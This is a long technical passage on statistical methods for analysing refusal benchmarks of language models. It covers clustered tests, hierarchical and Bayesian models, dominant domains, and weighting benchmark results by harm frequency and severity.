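The number of clusters matters most, counted at the level of the claim (domains or request families).

| Clusters | Main method | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 or more, similar in size | Clustered standard error or cluster bootstrap | Resample clusters, never single prompts |
| 10 to 50, similar in size | Clustered standard error with G/(G − 1) and a t distribution | Check against the sign-flip test |
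| 6 to 9, similar in size | Sign-flip test | Only a very consistent gap can be significant |
| 5 or fewer | No useful test of the wider claim | Limit the claim to these domains and cluster by family |
| 10 or more, unequal in size | Cluster jackknife with the wild cluster bootstrap | Decide first between pooled and domain-averaged rates |

The boundaries are rules of thumb. Simulations of clustered trials have found some excess false positives even with 70 clusters, and a set of 60 clusters can behave like a much smaller set if a few clusters hold most of the prompts. With fewer than ten clusters of unequal size, the sign-flip test is still usable because it does not require equal sizes, but the largest cluster may almost entirely determine the result.

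When refusal bypass is rare, a benchmark can have fewer useful clusters than it seems to have. Suppose that in ten domains of 20 prompts, condition B produces three more answers than condition A in each of four domains, and the conditions agree on every other prompt. An exact McNemar test on the 12 disagreements gives p ≈ 0.0005, but it assumes that the disagreements are independent. A t-test on the ten domain differences gives p ≈ 0.037, but it assumes a normal distribution, which six zeros and four threes plainly do not follow. A sign-flip test gives p = 2/16, or 0.125, because only four domains differ at all. Of the three, the sign-flip test is the most defensible for a claim about other domains.

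Before choosing a test, the analyst should therefore use earlier runs to estimate how many clusters are likely to contain any disagreement. With fewer than six, no sign-flip test can reach significance at the 5% level, and collecting more answers to the same prompts helps only if it reveals disagreements in more clusters. Adding new domains, or prompts that the models refuse less consistently, would help more. With enough clusters, the analyst should specify the main test, the clusters and the rule for ties before running the benchmark, because the choice among clustered tests alone changed the p-value in the 200-prompt example from 0.027 to 0.094.

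## Hierarchical models for few or unlabelled clusters

The tests in the previous section give a single result for the average gap between conditions. A hierarchical model estimates the gaps in all domains at once, along with how much they vary, and can include several levels of clustering. It requires assumptions about how similar the domains are, which matter most when there are few domains.

### Pulling small domains towards the average

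Suppose a fraud domain has five prompts and the model answers two of them. The domain's rate of 40% is very noisy, while the rate across all domains is more precise but may not fit fraud. A hierarchical model estimates the fraud rate as a weighted average of the two. It assumes that each domain has its own true rate and that these rates come from a common distribution. The analyst estimates the average and spread of that distribution from all the domains.

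The same method works for gaps. Let g be a domain's observed gap and s² its sampling variance, which depends on the number of prompts. Let μ be the average true gap and τ the standard deviation of the true gaps across domains. If both kinds of variation are normal, the best estimate of the domain's true gap is

μ + w(g − μ), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

In the 200-prompt example, the domain gaps are 40, 30, 25, 20, 10, 0, 0, −5, −5 and −5 points, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points. Sampling error with 20 prompts per domain has a standard deviation of about 11.3 points. Subtracting the sampling variance from the variance of the gaps gives a τ of about 12 points, so w is 0.54. The estimate for the domain with a 40-point gap falls to 27 points, and the estimates for the three domains at −5 points rise to 2. If a domain with a 40-point gap had only five prompts, w would be 0.23 and its estimate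 would be about 18 points.

Statisticians call this partial pooling. It protects against reading too much into the worst domain's result, since an extreme result is usually partly luck. But it also pulls the estimate for a small domain toward the average when B really fails badly there, so an evaluator should publish the raw counts next to the estimates.

### A logistic model for the paired comparison

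Because each outcome is 0 or 1, analysts usually model the log odds of an answer. Let p be the probability that the model answers prompt i in domain d, and let x be 0 under condition A and 1 under condition B. Then

log[p / (1 − p)] = α + u_d + v_i + (β + b_d)x.

The term u_d shifts the log odds for every prompt in domain d, and v_i shifts them for prompt i alone. The effect of B is β in a typical domain and β + b_d in domain d. The u, v and b terms each come from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a spread that the analyst estimates. Request families can have their own terms.

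Both conditions share u_d and v_i, so these terms largely cancel in the comparison. Without b_d, the model assumes that B multiplies the odds of an answer by the same factor in every domain. In the 200-prompt example, the standard matched-pairs estimate of that factor is 39/17, or 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 4.1.

This interval is too narrow for a claim about other domains because it leaves out the error from sampling only ten of them. In a percentage-point version of the model, the standard error of the 11-point gap is the ordinary 3.7 points without b_d and the clustered 5.3 points with it. The simulations by Aarts and co-authors showed the same problem.

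The omission is easy to miss because a random effect for each cluster appears to account for clustering. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models on yes/no questions about 200 research papers. Its regression includes a random effect for each paper but assumes that each language model's effect is the same for every paper. If a language model misreads a paper and answers several questions differently as a result, the regression treats those answers as separate evidence.

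Analysts also have to convert β into percentage points. The pooled rates of 29.5% and 18.5% give an odds ratio of 1.8, compared with 2.3 within prompts, because averaging over prompts of very different difficulty pulls the ratio toward 1. Analysts usually calculate each prompt's predicted probability under A and B and average the differences. For a claim about new domains, they also draw new values of u_d and b_d.

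How much an effect varies also depends on the scale. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), differences in how particular models did on particular items accounted for 13% of the variation in results on SciCode, a coding benchmark, when analysed with a linear model, but only 1.2% with a logistic one. A small spread in b_d therefore doesn't rule out large differences between domains in percentage points.

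### How often intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* that evaluators should not rely on the central limit theorem for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. Under the theorem, averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. They measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

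For clustered questions, they drew a model's overall success rate θ uniformly between 0 and 1, and d from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution. Each cluster had five questions, and its success rate came from a Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)) distribution, which has mean θ. The intra-cluster correlation is ρ = 1/(d + 1). They used 100 values of θ and 200 datasets for each, with 2, 6, 20 or 60 clusters.

Their Bayesian method fits the same model. Once the cluster rates are averaged out, the number of successes in a cluster follows a beta-binomial distribution. The analyst draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data, and weights each pair by the probability of the observed counts given that pair. The analyst then resamples the pairs in proportion to their weights and takes the middle 95% of the resampled θ values as the interval.

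Only this method had the right coverage at every sample size. With few clusters, coverage was too low for both the ordinary interval and Miller's clustered interval. The ordinary interval's coverage is low because of the design effect. The average ρ in the simulation is about 0.6, which gives a design effect of 3.4 and coverage of only about 71%, even with 60 clusters. Miller's interval improves as clusters are added. If cluster averages were normally distributed, its coverage would be 60% with two clusters, 87% with six, 93% with 20 and 94% with 60. Binary outcomes can lower its coverage further, because the standard error is zero whenever all the clusters have the same rate.

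Bayesian intervals have exactly the right average coverage when the true values come from the prior, so the Bayesian result is less impressive than it looks. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with θ drawn from three other distributions, and with θ fixed at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95. Coverage stayed close to the target, but they always drew d from the Gamma(1, 1) distribution that the method assumes.

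That prior suits small clusters of very similar questions but not large domains. It gives ρ only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being below 0.1, so 10,000 draws would contain about one such value. For a benchmark whose domains have ρ = 0.05, the interval would usually be too wide and might depend on a single draw. An analyst should choose a prior that allows small correlations and draw more samples where they are needed.

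Bowyer and colleagues also simulated two models answering the same questions, but the questions were independent of one another. A refusal comparison is usually both paired and clustered, and neither simulation covers that combination.

### HiBayES

A beta-binomial model with one level of clusters can't represent request families inside domains, or several models tested on the same prompts. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework and open-source software, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, for such cases. The software fits Bayesian models with levels for domains, subdomains, items and repeated answers. In a comparison of two language models, each can have its own domain effects, so the gap between them can vary by domain, as b_d does.

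HiBayES also compares models of the same data by estimating how well each would predict new results. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, most tasks had a success rate of 0 or 1 over repeated attempts, and a beta-binomial model fitted better than a binomial one. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek report a similar improvement on a mathematics benchmark and another agent benchmark. Repeated answers to harmful prompts may follow the same pattern if a language model reliably refuses some prompts and reliably answers others.

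Some of the claims for HiBayES are too strong. Luettgau and colleagues say that conventional error bars for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were much narrower than their model's intervals, but they compared bars of one standard error with 95% intervals. For coding, with a success rate of 47% on 1,257 items, an ordinary 95% interval is 44% to 50%, and theirs is 44% to 49%. For reasoning, both are 83% to 85%.

HiBayES also uses a risky rule for comparing two models. It treats them as different if their 95% intervals don't overlap, and as equivalent if one interval lies entirely inside the other. A very small test gives a wide interval that can easily contain the other model's, so a lack of data can count as evidence of equivalence. The rule also ignores pairing. In the 200-prompt example, the separate intervals run from 13% to 24% for A and from 23% to 36% for B. Because they overlap slightly, the comparison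 is inconclusive under the rule, although McNemar's test on the same independent prompts gives p ≈ 0.003. An analyst who uses HiBayES should calculate an interval for the difference itself.

*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that hierarchical models gave estimates of the effect of reasoning that were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap. However, a strong prior can make an estimate stable even when it is wrong.

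### Priors when there are few domains

Ten domains provide little information about how much effects vary between domains. In the 200-prompt example, the estimate of τ is 12 points, but its 95% interval runs from 0 to about 28. A Bayesian analysis combines this weak evidence with a prior for τ. A common choice is the half-normal distribution, the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero. A smaller scale means the analyst expects domains to be more alike. The following results use the normal model for gaps, with the sampling variance treated as known.

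| Prior for τ | 95% interval for the average gap | Estimate for the domain with a 40-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 5 points | 3 to 19 points | 17 points |
| Half-normal, scale 10 points | 1 to 21 points | 23 points |
| Half-normal, scale 20 points | about 0 to 22 points | 25 points |
| Flat | −1 to 23 points | 27 points |

The flat prior gives almost the same interval as the t-test on domain totals. The narrowest prior moves the interval well away from zero, but only by assuming that the effect of B is similar across domains, which an analyst would need to show to support a claim about other domains. The analyst should therefore set the prior before running the benchmark, preferably using earlier comparisons of similar models, and also report the interval under at least one wider prior.

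Luettgau and colleagues' coding and reasoning example uses a very narrow prior for the spread of the domains' log odds. The prior is half-normal with scale 0.1, so values above 0.2 have only about a 5% chance. Yet the success rates of 47% and 84% differ by 1.78 in log odds, which suggests a spread of about 1.3. A rough calculation puts the model's estimate of this spread near 0.35. The prior hardly changes the two domain rates, because they are based on thousands of answers, but it strongly affects the interval for overall performance.

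Methods can also give very different estimates of the variation between groups. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimated how much of the variation in GAIA results came from the agent rather than the language model it used. The share was 4.1% in a linear mixed model and 47.1% in the Bayesian version of that model. The Bayesian figures are posterior means, which a few very large values may have raised.

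When a model refuses every prompt in a domain, the data put no lower limit on the log odds of answering, so the point estimate depends partly on the prior. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) had the opposite case, in which agents chose the target product every time, and based its conclusions on the end of the interval that the data determined. For a domain where the model refuses every prompt, that would be the upper end.

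With very few groups, it helps to fit the model both with and without pooling. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) did this in a trial of whether a language model helped novices with five laboratory tasks. One set of models estimated the effect on each task separately, and another partially pooled the effects. The study chose between its participant-level models by how well they predicted left-out data. But good prediction on five tasks is weak evidence about a sixth, and the same applies to five domains of harmful prompts.

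### Clusters inferred from the text

The models described so far need to know which prompts belong together. Llewellyn and colleagues presented a method for unlabelled prompts at an ICML workshop in 2026. For a benchmark of n prompts, it works as follows:

1. Convert each prompt to an embedding.
2. Draw a number of clusters, S, from a prior with an average of about n/2 + 1.
3. Merge the most similar prompts or groups until S clusters remain.
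4. Give every prompt in a cluster the same success probability, with a uniform prior. After x successes in t attempts, draw that probability from a Beta(1 + x, 1 + t − x) distribution.
5. Average the S probabilities, with equal weight for each cluster.
6. Repeat 10,000 times, weighting each draw by the probability of the observed outcomes given its clusters.

The weights in the last step, called importance weights, favour groupings in which similar prompts also have similar success rates.

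Llewellyn and colleagues tested the method on four sets of 36 to 64 attack prompts from Garak, with 25 answers per prompt from each of two models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B. It predicted the results of held-out prompts with 4% to 73% less error than standard methods. They conclude that standard methods overstate the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

The lower errors are good evidence that similar prompts had similar success rates in these tests, but they don't show that the method estimates the overall rate more accurately. The study used human cluster labels to spread each cluster across the training and test sets, so most test prompts were new prompts from clusters already seen in training. The factor of 1.3 to 5.6 also treats each cluster as one observation, which is correct only if ρ = 1. With clusters of four and ρ = 0.3, the true factor would be 1.9 rather than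 4.

There is little evidence for using the method on refusal benchmarks. The study uses HarmBench only in its preliminary check for clustering. One of the four Garak sets tests whether a model writes code that names nonexistent software packages, which has little to do with refusing harmful requests. Both models have only 2.8 billion parameters.

### What equal weights and narrow intervals mean

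Giving each cluster equal weight changes what the average measures. Suppose a benchmark has ten rewordings of one request, which the model answers 90% of the time, and ten unrelated requests, which it answers 10% of the time. The pooled rate is 50%, but the average over the 11 distinct requests is 17%. Both averages can be right because they measure different quantities, although Llewellyn and colleagues describe their method as a correction for bias.

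The average over clusters also depends on how the prompts are grouped. The table gives three of the study's results, with intervals in brackets. "AnsiRaw" prompts ask for terminal control codes, and "Repeat" prompts ask for endless repetition.

| Prompts and model | Standard method | Clusters from embeddings | Clusters from TF-IDF | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnsiRaw, Mamba | 31% (22–40) | 26% (24–28) | 25% (25–26) | 20% (20–20) |
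| AnsiRaw, Pythia | 21% (13–28) | 24% (24–24) | 24% (24–25) | 23% (23–24) |
| Repeat, Pythia | 70% (65–75) | 67% (64–69) | 73% (70–76) | 70% (68–72) |

In the last row, the intervals from the two automatic groupings don't overlap, although both are computed from the same answers. On AnsiRaw, Mamba has the higher rate under both automatic groupings and the lower rate under the human labels. The method also infers the number of clusters separately for each model, partly from that model's outcomes, so it can weight the same prompts differently for two models. A paired comparison needs one grouping for both conditions, fixed in advance.

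Most of the cluster-based intervals in the table are narrower than the standard ones, although correcting for clustering normally widens an interval. The standard interval includes variation between prompts, but the cluster-based method leaves out variation between clusters because it averages their probabilities without treating the clusters as a sample. Suppose there are 20 clusters of three prompts, with 25 responses per prompt, and the model always answers in ten clusters and always refuses in the other ten. With this grouping, the method's interval would run from about 49% to 51%, while an interval for new clusters of the same kind would run from about 26% to 74%.

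Keeping the clusters fixed is reasonable when the claim covers only those clusters. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) treats software applications this way. It averages an agent's results within each application and resamples the scenarios within each application, but never the applications themselves. Unlike Llewellyn and colleagues' method, this allows for variation between scenarios in the same application.

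Some of the intervals also seem narrower than the method's own assumptions imply. As a baseline, the study put all the AnsiRaw prompts in one cluster and reported an interval of 31% to 31% for Mamba. With 58 prompts and 25 answers each, the model as described should give about 29% to 33%. The sampling procedure may be another problem. An overstatement factor of 5.6 implies far fewer clusters than the prior's average. For sets of this size, at most about ten of the 10,000 draws would have so few. Those few draws could then determine the result, and the study reports no check for this.

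The uniform prior causes a different problem when answers are rare. Suppose a model responds once to each of 200 prompts, in 50 families of four, and refuses them all. Each family's probability of an answer then has a Beta(1, 5) distribution, with a mean of 1/6. The method would estimate an attack success rate of 17%, with an interval from 13% to 21%, although the model never answered. Partial pooling would avoid this, because 50 families without an answer are strong evidence that the typical rate is low. Llewellyn and colleagues suggest estimating the priors' parameters from the data as an extension, though mainly to let rates vary within clusters.

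If a refusal benchmark has no labels, an analyst can still use the embeddings to propose request families. After checking these families, the analyst can use them in a cluster bootstrap or as an extra level in the logistic model.

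## When one domain supplies most of the prompts

The ten domains in the previous section were equal in size. Suppose instead that 110 of the 200 prompts concern cybercrime and each of the other nine domains has ten.

| Domain | Prompts | Answered only under B | Answered only under A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 110 | 30 | 8 | 20 points |
| Each of the nine others | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 points |
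| All ten | 200 | 39 | 17 | 11 points |

The totals match the earlier ones, so the pooled gap is still 11 points and McNemar's test still gives p ≈ 0.003. But cybercrime now accounts for the entire difference, since the disagreements in the other domains split 9 to 9. The domain-averaged gap, which counts each domain equally, is 20/10 = 2 points.

| Analysis | p-value with equal domains | p-value with one large domain |
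|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test, ignoring domains | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Miller's clustered standard error, normal cut-off | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| Clustered standard error with 10/9, t with 9 degrees of freedom | 0.066 | 0.077 |
| Cluster jackknife, t with 9 degrees of freedom | 0.066 | 0.33 |
| Obuchowski's test | 0.086 | 0.34 |
| t-test on the ten domain gaps | 0.066 | 0.34 |
| Sign-flip test | 0.094 | 1 |

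The clustered standard error is 5.5 points, barely more than the 5.3 points for equal domains, so t = 11/5.5 = 2.0. With Miller's version, an analyst would still call the result significant at the 5% level. The last four methods give no evidence for a claim about other domains. In the sign-flip test, only one domain is nonzero, and flipping its sign changes 22 to −22, which is equally far from zero, so the p-value must be 1.

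The t-test on domain gaps tests the average gap of 2 points, which has a standard error of 2.0, giving t = 1.0. That standard error is artificially small, because chance would normally produce fewer than nine exact ties. With so few prompts per domain, sampling error within the domains would by itself give a standard error of about 4.5 points.

### Why the clustered standard error barely changes

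The clustered standard error depends on how far each domain's net difference deviates from the value it would have if the pooled gap applied everywhere. For cybercrime that value is 110 × 0.11 = 12.1, so the deviation is 22 − 12.1 = 9.9. But cybercrime supplies 55% of the prompts and has pulled the pooled gap towards its own. Measured against the gap in the other nine domains, which is zero, the deviation would be 22. Because the formula squares the deviations, it captures only about a fifth of the variation that cybercrime contributes.

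The cluster jackknife corrects for this pull. Leaving out a domain changes the pooled gap by the domain's deviation divided by the number of remaining prompts. For cybercrime, that is 9.9/90, or 11 points. The ordinary formula divides by all 200 prompts instead, which gives 5 points. The resulting jackknife standard error is 10.6 points, and t is 1.04. Obuchowski's test and the sign-flip test avoid the problem by measuring deviations from zero.

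The clustered t-statistic can even grow as a benchmark becomes more lopsided. Let w be the large domain's share of the prompts, and suppose that the other nine domains are equal in size and have no net difference. Substituting into the formula gives

t = 0.9 / (1 − w).

The size of the large domain's gap cancels out of t. With w = 0.55, t is 2.0 whether the model answers two or a hundred more cybercrime prompts under B.

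| Large domain's share of prompts | Clustered t | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 0.23 |
| 55% | 2.0 | 0.077 |
| 70% | 3.0 | 0.015 |
| 80% | 4.5 | 0.0015 |

In every row, only one domain shows a difference, so the evidence about other domains does not improve from one row to the next. The result is nevertheless significant at the 5% level when that domain supplies more than about 60% of the prompts.

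Ties already affected the wild cluster bootstrap with equal domains. Here, every bootstrap statistic ties with the original, so the p-value depends entirely on whether ties are counted. It is 0 if only strictly larger statistics count, as in MacKinnon (2026), *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, and 1 if ties count too.

### What the p-value of 0.003 still supports

McNemar's result is still correct for a claim about new prompts from the same ten domains in the same proportions, as long as prompts within a domain are independent. It is also still fair evidence for the narrower claim about these exact 200 prompts.

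The evidence for cybercrime alone is stronger. The disagreements there split 30 to 8, which gives a McNemar statistic of 12.7 and p ≈ 0.0004. If the cybercrime prompts came in request families of four with ρ = 0.3, the design effect of 1.9 would raise p to about 0.01. Either way, the data support the claim that the model answers more cybercrime requests under B.

The gap across the other nine domains combined is zero, but they contain only 90 prompts, so the 95% interval runs from about −9 to 9 points. B could be several points worse in those domains, and this benchmark would probably not detect it.

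### The design effect for unequal domains

The earlier formula for the design effect assumed equal clusters. When the domain sizes m differ, counting the correlated pairs in the same way gives

design effect = 1 + (Σm²/n − 1)ρ,

where n is the total number of prompts. Large domains matter disproportionately because their sizes are squared. Here Σm² is 110² + 9 × 10² = 13,000, and Σm²/n is 65, compared with 20 for equal domains.

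| Domains, with ρ = 0.05 | Prompts | Design effect | Effective sample size | False positives if the test ignores domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 20 | 200 | 1.95 | 103 | 16% |
| One of 110 and nine of 10 | 200 | 4.2 | 48 | 34% |
| Ten of 10 | 100 | 1.45 | 69 | 10% |

The last row shows the benchmark after randomly discarding 100 of the cybercrime prompts. The smaller benchmark has a larger effective sample size for a claim about harmful requests in general, because the discarded prompts mostly gave cybercrime too much influence over the average. Keeping those prompts and giving them less weight is better than discarding them, since they are useful for measuring cybercrime. Adding prompts in the existing shares would achieve little. Even with unlimited prompts, the effective sample size could not exceed 62, compared with 200 for ten equal domains.

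### How many domains there really are

The effective number of clusters expresses the same imbalance as a count. Carter, Schnepel and Steigerwald (2017), in *Asymptotic Behavior of a t-Test Robust to Cluster Heterogeneity*, developed it as a guide to how a clustered t-test will behave. If c is a cluster's contribution to the variance of the estimate, the effective number is

(Σc)² / Σc².

The effective number of clusters equals the actual number when every cluster contributes equally to the variance, and approaches 1 when one cluster supplies nearly all of it. For a plain average with ρ = 0, c is proportional to the number of prompts in the cluster, so the formula becomes n²/Σm². Here that is 40,000/13,000, or about 3.1, so the ten domains count as roughly three equal ones.

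That figure is optimistic because it assumes ρ = 0. With ρ = 0.05, cybercrime contributes 84% of the variance and the effective number falls to 1.4. With ρ = 1, the value Carter and colleagues suggest, it falls to 1.2. The ρ = 0 figure is still a convenient first check because an analyst can calculate it before running any model.

Econometric simulations show that having many clusters doesn't remove the problem if their sizes differ enough. In *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Wildly Different Cluster Sizes*, MacKinnon and Webb (2017) simulated data with no true effect, using 2,000 observations in 50 clusters, more than the 42 that a well-known textbook had suggested were enough for reliable results. They repeated each setting 400,000 times. With equal clusters, the usual clustered test at the 5% level gave false positives in 5.0% to 6.7% of samples. When cluster sizes were proportional to the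 populations of US states, so that the largest cluster held about 12% of the observations, the range was 5.7% to 10.7%.

The wild cluster bootstrap's false-positive rate stayed between 4.9% and 5.3% in both designs. MacKinnon and Webb also tried a t distribution whose degrees of freedom were the effective number of clusters minus one. This test was often too cautious for the state-sized clusters, with false-positive rates as low as 2.1%. In the cybercrime example, where the effective number of clusters is 3.1, it would raise the clustered p-value from 0.077 to about 0.18.

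These simulations tested the slope of a regression, not an average of paired differences, so the exact rates don't apply here. Their cluster sizes were also much less uneven than those of a benchmark in which one domain holds 55% of the prompts. MacKinnon describes a closer case, with 19 clusters of 500 observations and one of 10,000. He expects every method to be very unreliable for that sample because one cluster holds more than half the data. By the formula above, its 20 clusters count as 3.6. A single very small cluster does little harm, so 19 clusters of 500 and one of ten would behave almost like 19 equal clusters.

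In one of MacKinnon's real-data examples, the choice of method matters even without such an extreme cluster. A field experiment tested whether meeting successful women who had majored in economics made female students more likely to take another economics course. It covered 627 students in 12 classes, which ranged in size from 12 to 104, and the effective number of clusters was 8.5 at ρ = 0. The usual clustered standard error gave p = 0.021, the jackknife 0.055 and one form of cluster bootstrap 0.10. Unequal class sizes only partly explain the differences, since all the treated students were in four of the classes.

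For the cybercrime example, the jackknife p-value of 0.33 is more sensible than 0.077, but it is also inaccurate. Ten domains this imbalanced can't support a trustworthy test of a claim about domains outside the benchmark.

### Checking for a dominant domain

An analyst can detect the problem with simple calculations on the domain counts.

| Check | Equal domains | One large domain |
|---|---|---|
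| Largest share of the prompts | 10% | 55% |
| Largest share of the net difference | 36% | 100% |
| Pooled gap after leaving out one domain | 7.8 to 12.8 points | 0 to 11.6 points |
| Pooled gap and domain-averaged gap | 11 and 11 points | 11 and 2 points |

The share of prompts shows which domain could determine the result, but identifying the one that did requires each domain's share of the net difference. Even a small domain can produce much of the difference if B fails badly there. A domain's share of the net difference can exceed 100% when other domains have gaps in the opposite direction.

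The cluster jackknife uses the leave-one-out gaps in the third row. MacKinnon recommends caution when one or two of these estimates differ greatly from the full estimate, because the model may not suit every cluster. In the equal-domain example, the gap is at least 7.8 points whichever domain is deleted, so no single domain is responsible for the result. In the example with one large domain, deleting cybercrime removes the gap.

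Deleting the domain with the largest gap always shrinks the pooled gap, so some change is expected. Analysts delete domains to check how far the claim extends, and they should not drop an awkward domain and report the remaining result as the main one.

Comparing the pooled and domain-averaged gaps is quicker but can miss problems. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of security tools for language models, reports both kinds of average across its source datasets and treats a large difference between them as a sign of skew. Close agreement is less informative because the two averages are identical when all domains are the same size, even if one domain produces the entire gap.

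A general statistical test can check whether B's effect differs between domains. It squares the difference between each domain's gap and a weighted average gap, divides by the sampling variance of that domain's gap, and adds up the results. In the cybercrime example, the gap is 20 points in one domain and zero in the others, but the total is 7.6 with nine degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.58), so an analyst might conclude that the effect is the same everywhere. The test has little power because it is designed to detect any pattern of differences across ten domains, nine of which have only ten prompts.

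Comparing cybercrime with the other nine domains combined is more effective. The difference between the two gaps is 20 points (standard error 7.1), which gives p ≈ 0.005. This p-value is valid if the analyst singled out cybercrime for its size before seeing the results. If the analyst chose it because its gap was the most extreme of the ten, multiplying the p-value by ten to allow for the search raises it to about 0.05.

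### Hidden effects and reversed rankings

A dominant domain can also hide a difference. With the same domain sizes, if the model under B answers 11 fewer cybercrime prompts and one more prompt in each of the other domains, B has two fewer answers in total and looks 1 point safer on the pooled rate. On the domain-averaged rate, B is 8 points worse, because it is 10 points worse in nine domains and 10 points better in one.

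When both conditions receive the same prompts, such a reversal can occur only if B is worse than A in some domains and better in others. Each domain has the same weight under A and B, so if B is worse in every domain, it is also worse on any average across them. This is not guaranteed when two developers use different prompts. Suppose model X answers 10% of cybercrime requests and 40% of fraud requests, while model Y answers 15% and 45%. X is safer in both domains. But if 80% of X's prompts concern fraud and 80% of Y's concern cybercrime, the pooled rates are 34% for X and 21% for Y, an example of Simpson's paradox.

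HarmBench's overall refusal score can hide large changes in individual categories. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines results that HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, published for 81 models on 398 HarmBench prompts. Of these prompts, 100 concern copyright, 56 concern chemical and biological harm, and 25 concern harassment. By the formula above, the seven categories count as 5.9 equal ones, so the imbalance is far milder than in the cybercrime example. Even so, if a model's rate of refusal bypass fell by 20 percentage points for copyright and rose by 35 for chemical and biological harm, its overall score would hardly change.

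Stewart and colleagues asked whether a single tendency to refuse could explain which prompts each model passed. They fitted statistical models to part of the results and predicted the rest, measuring error by log-loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions. The best version with one tendency per model had a log-loss of 0.322. Giving each model separate tendencies for standard, contextual and copyright prompts reduced it to 0.258. Using separate tendencies for the seven subject categories gave almost the same log-loss, 0.255.

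This is good evidence that the overall HarmBench score combines several kinds of behaviour, and it suggests that the form of a request matters about as much as its subject. It does not show that copyright prompts reverse any particular ranking, and the results cover only one pool of models, many of them related. Stewart and colleagues also found prompts on which models from different developers scored differently despite similar overall refusal ability. These differences mostly disappeared when the researchers matched models on ability within the relevant type of prompt. This fits with the overall score mixing separate behaviours, although they could not rule out real differences between developers in particular domains.

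HELM Safety also shows that benchmarks with equal weights can have unequal influence. It averages the scores from five benchmarks, four of which include harmful requests. On three of those four, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, and almost every model passed almost every prompt. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average was 67%. HarmBench therefore accounts for most of the differences between models across these four benchmarks.

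Benchmarks of general ability show clearer changes in ranking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared language models by subject and found that 29.5% of model pairs changed order when the subject switched from science to art and sports. In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), an analysis of leaderboard data, none of eight Claude models ranked in the overall top 20, but three ranked in the top five for one category of prompts. Neither study compares refusals, but both show that a model's overall rank can depend on which subjects the prompts cover.

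An average can also hide harm caused by an update. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute made it more biased about others. The combined results showed no such effect, but separating the questions by context revealed significant deterioration on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, but a real effect in a few groups can disappear from an average simply because other groups dilute or offset it.

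Sometimes the choice of average has little effect on the overall ranking. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of models trained on DNA, ranked 40 models by pooled performance and by an equal average over 13 categories. The rank correlation was 0.988, and both methods gave the same top five models. But agreement across 40 models of widely varying quality is weak evidence that two close competitors would keep their order, and two of the top five in *GENEB* swapped places.

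An average attack success rate depends on which attack methods it covers, as well as which domains. Nguyen and colleagues averaged keyword-based success rates over eight attack methods and three models and got 68.3%. Including requests made without any attack lowered the average to 62.1%. The two averages measure different things, so neither can be interpreted without a list of what it includes.

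### When unequal weights make sense

Equal weights are one choice among many. In general, the weighted gap is Σvg, where v is a domain's weight, g is its gap, and the weights add up to 1. In the cybercrime example, only cybercrime has a nonzero gap, so the weighted gap is 20 points times the weight on cybercrime.

| Weight on cybercrime | Reason for the weight | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Cybercrime is 2% of the harmful requests users send | 0.4 points |
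| 10% | Every domain counts equally | 2 points |
| 55% | Every prompt counts equally | 11 points |
| 100% | The claim concerns cybercrime only | 20 points |

Any of these can be right, depending on the decision the number is meant to inform. A developer estimating how often a product will give harmful answers needs weights based on real use. Someone assessing the risk of a catastrophe would put more weight on severe harms, even rare ones. The pooled rate is appropriate when the benchmark's mix was chosen to match the claim, but few mixes are chosen for that reason.

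Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, argue that benchmarks should account for both the severity and the likelihood of harm, as safety engineers do. To estimate likelihood, they multiply the share of harmful requests that a model answers in a category by that category's share of real user queries. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, answered 2.2% of harmful requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those about hate and toxicity. Multiplying gives estimates of about 1 and 7 harmful answers per 100,000 queries, respectively. The ratio between the two categories rises from about two to one on the benchmark to roughly six to one in use because queries about hate are more common.

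These estimates assume that the model responds to users' queries as it does to benchmark prompts, and they describe ordinary use, not deliberate attacks. Weighting by frequency alone would give almost no weight to a request for a biological weapon, so the calculation also needs a measure of severity.

Severity is harder to measure. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels. A scale from 1 to 5 may only rank harms, but an analyst who uses the scores as weights assumes that a 4 is twice as bad as a 2.

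### Restricting a benchmark to the gravest harms

A benchmark can avoid some of these judgements by including only harms that almost everyone considers grave. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *ClearHarm*, which has 179 prompts about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons. They argue that existing benchmarks include requests for medical advice or political arguments that a model may reasonably answer. Developers can also legitimately set different limits on sexual content or graphic violence, which makes comparisons between their models hard to interpret.

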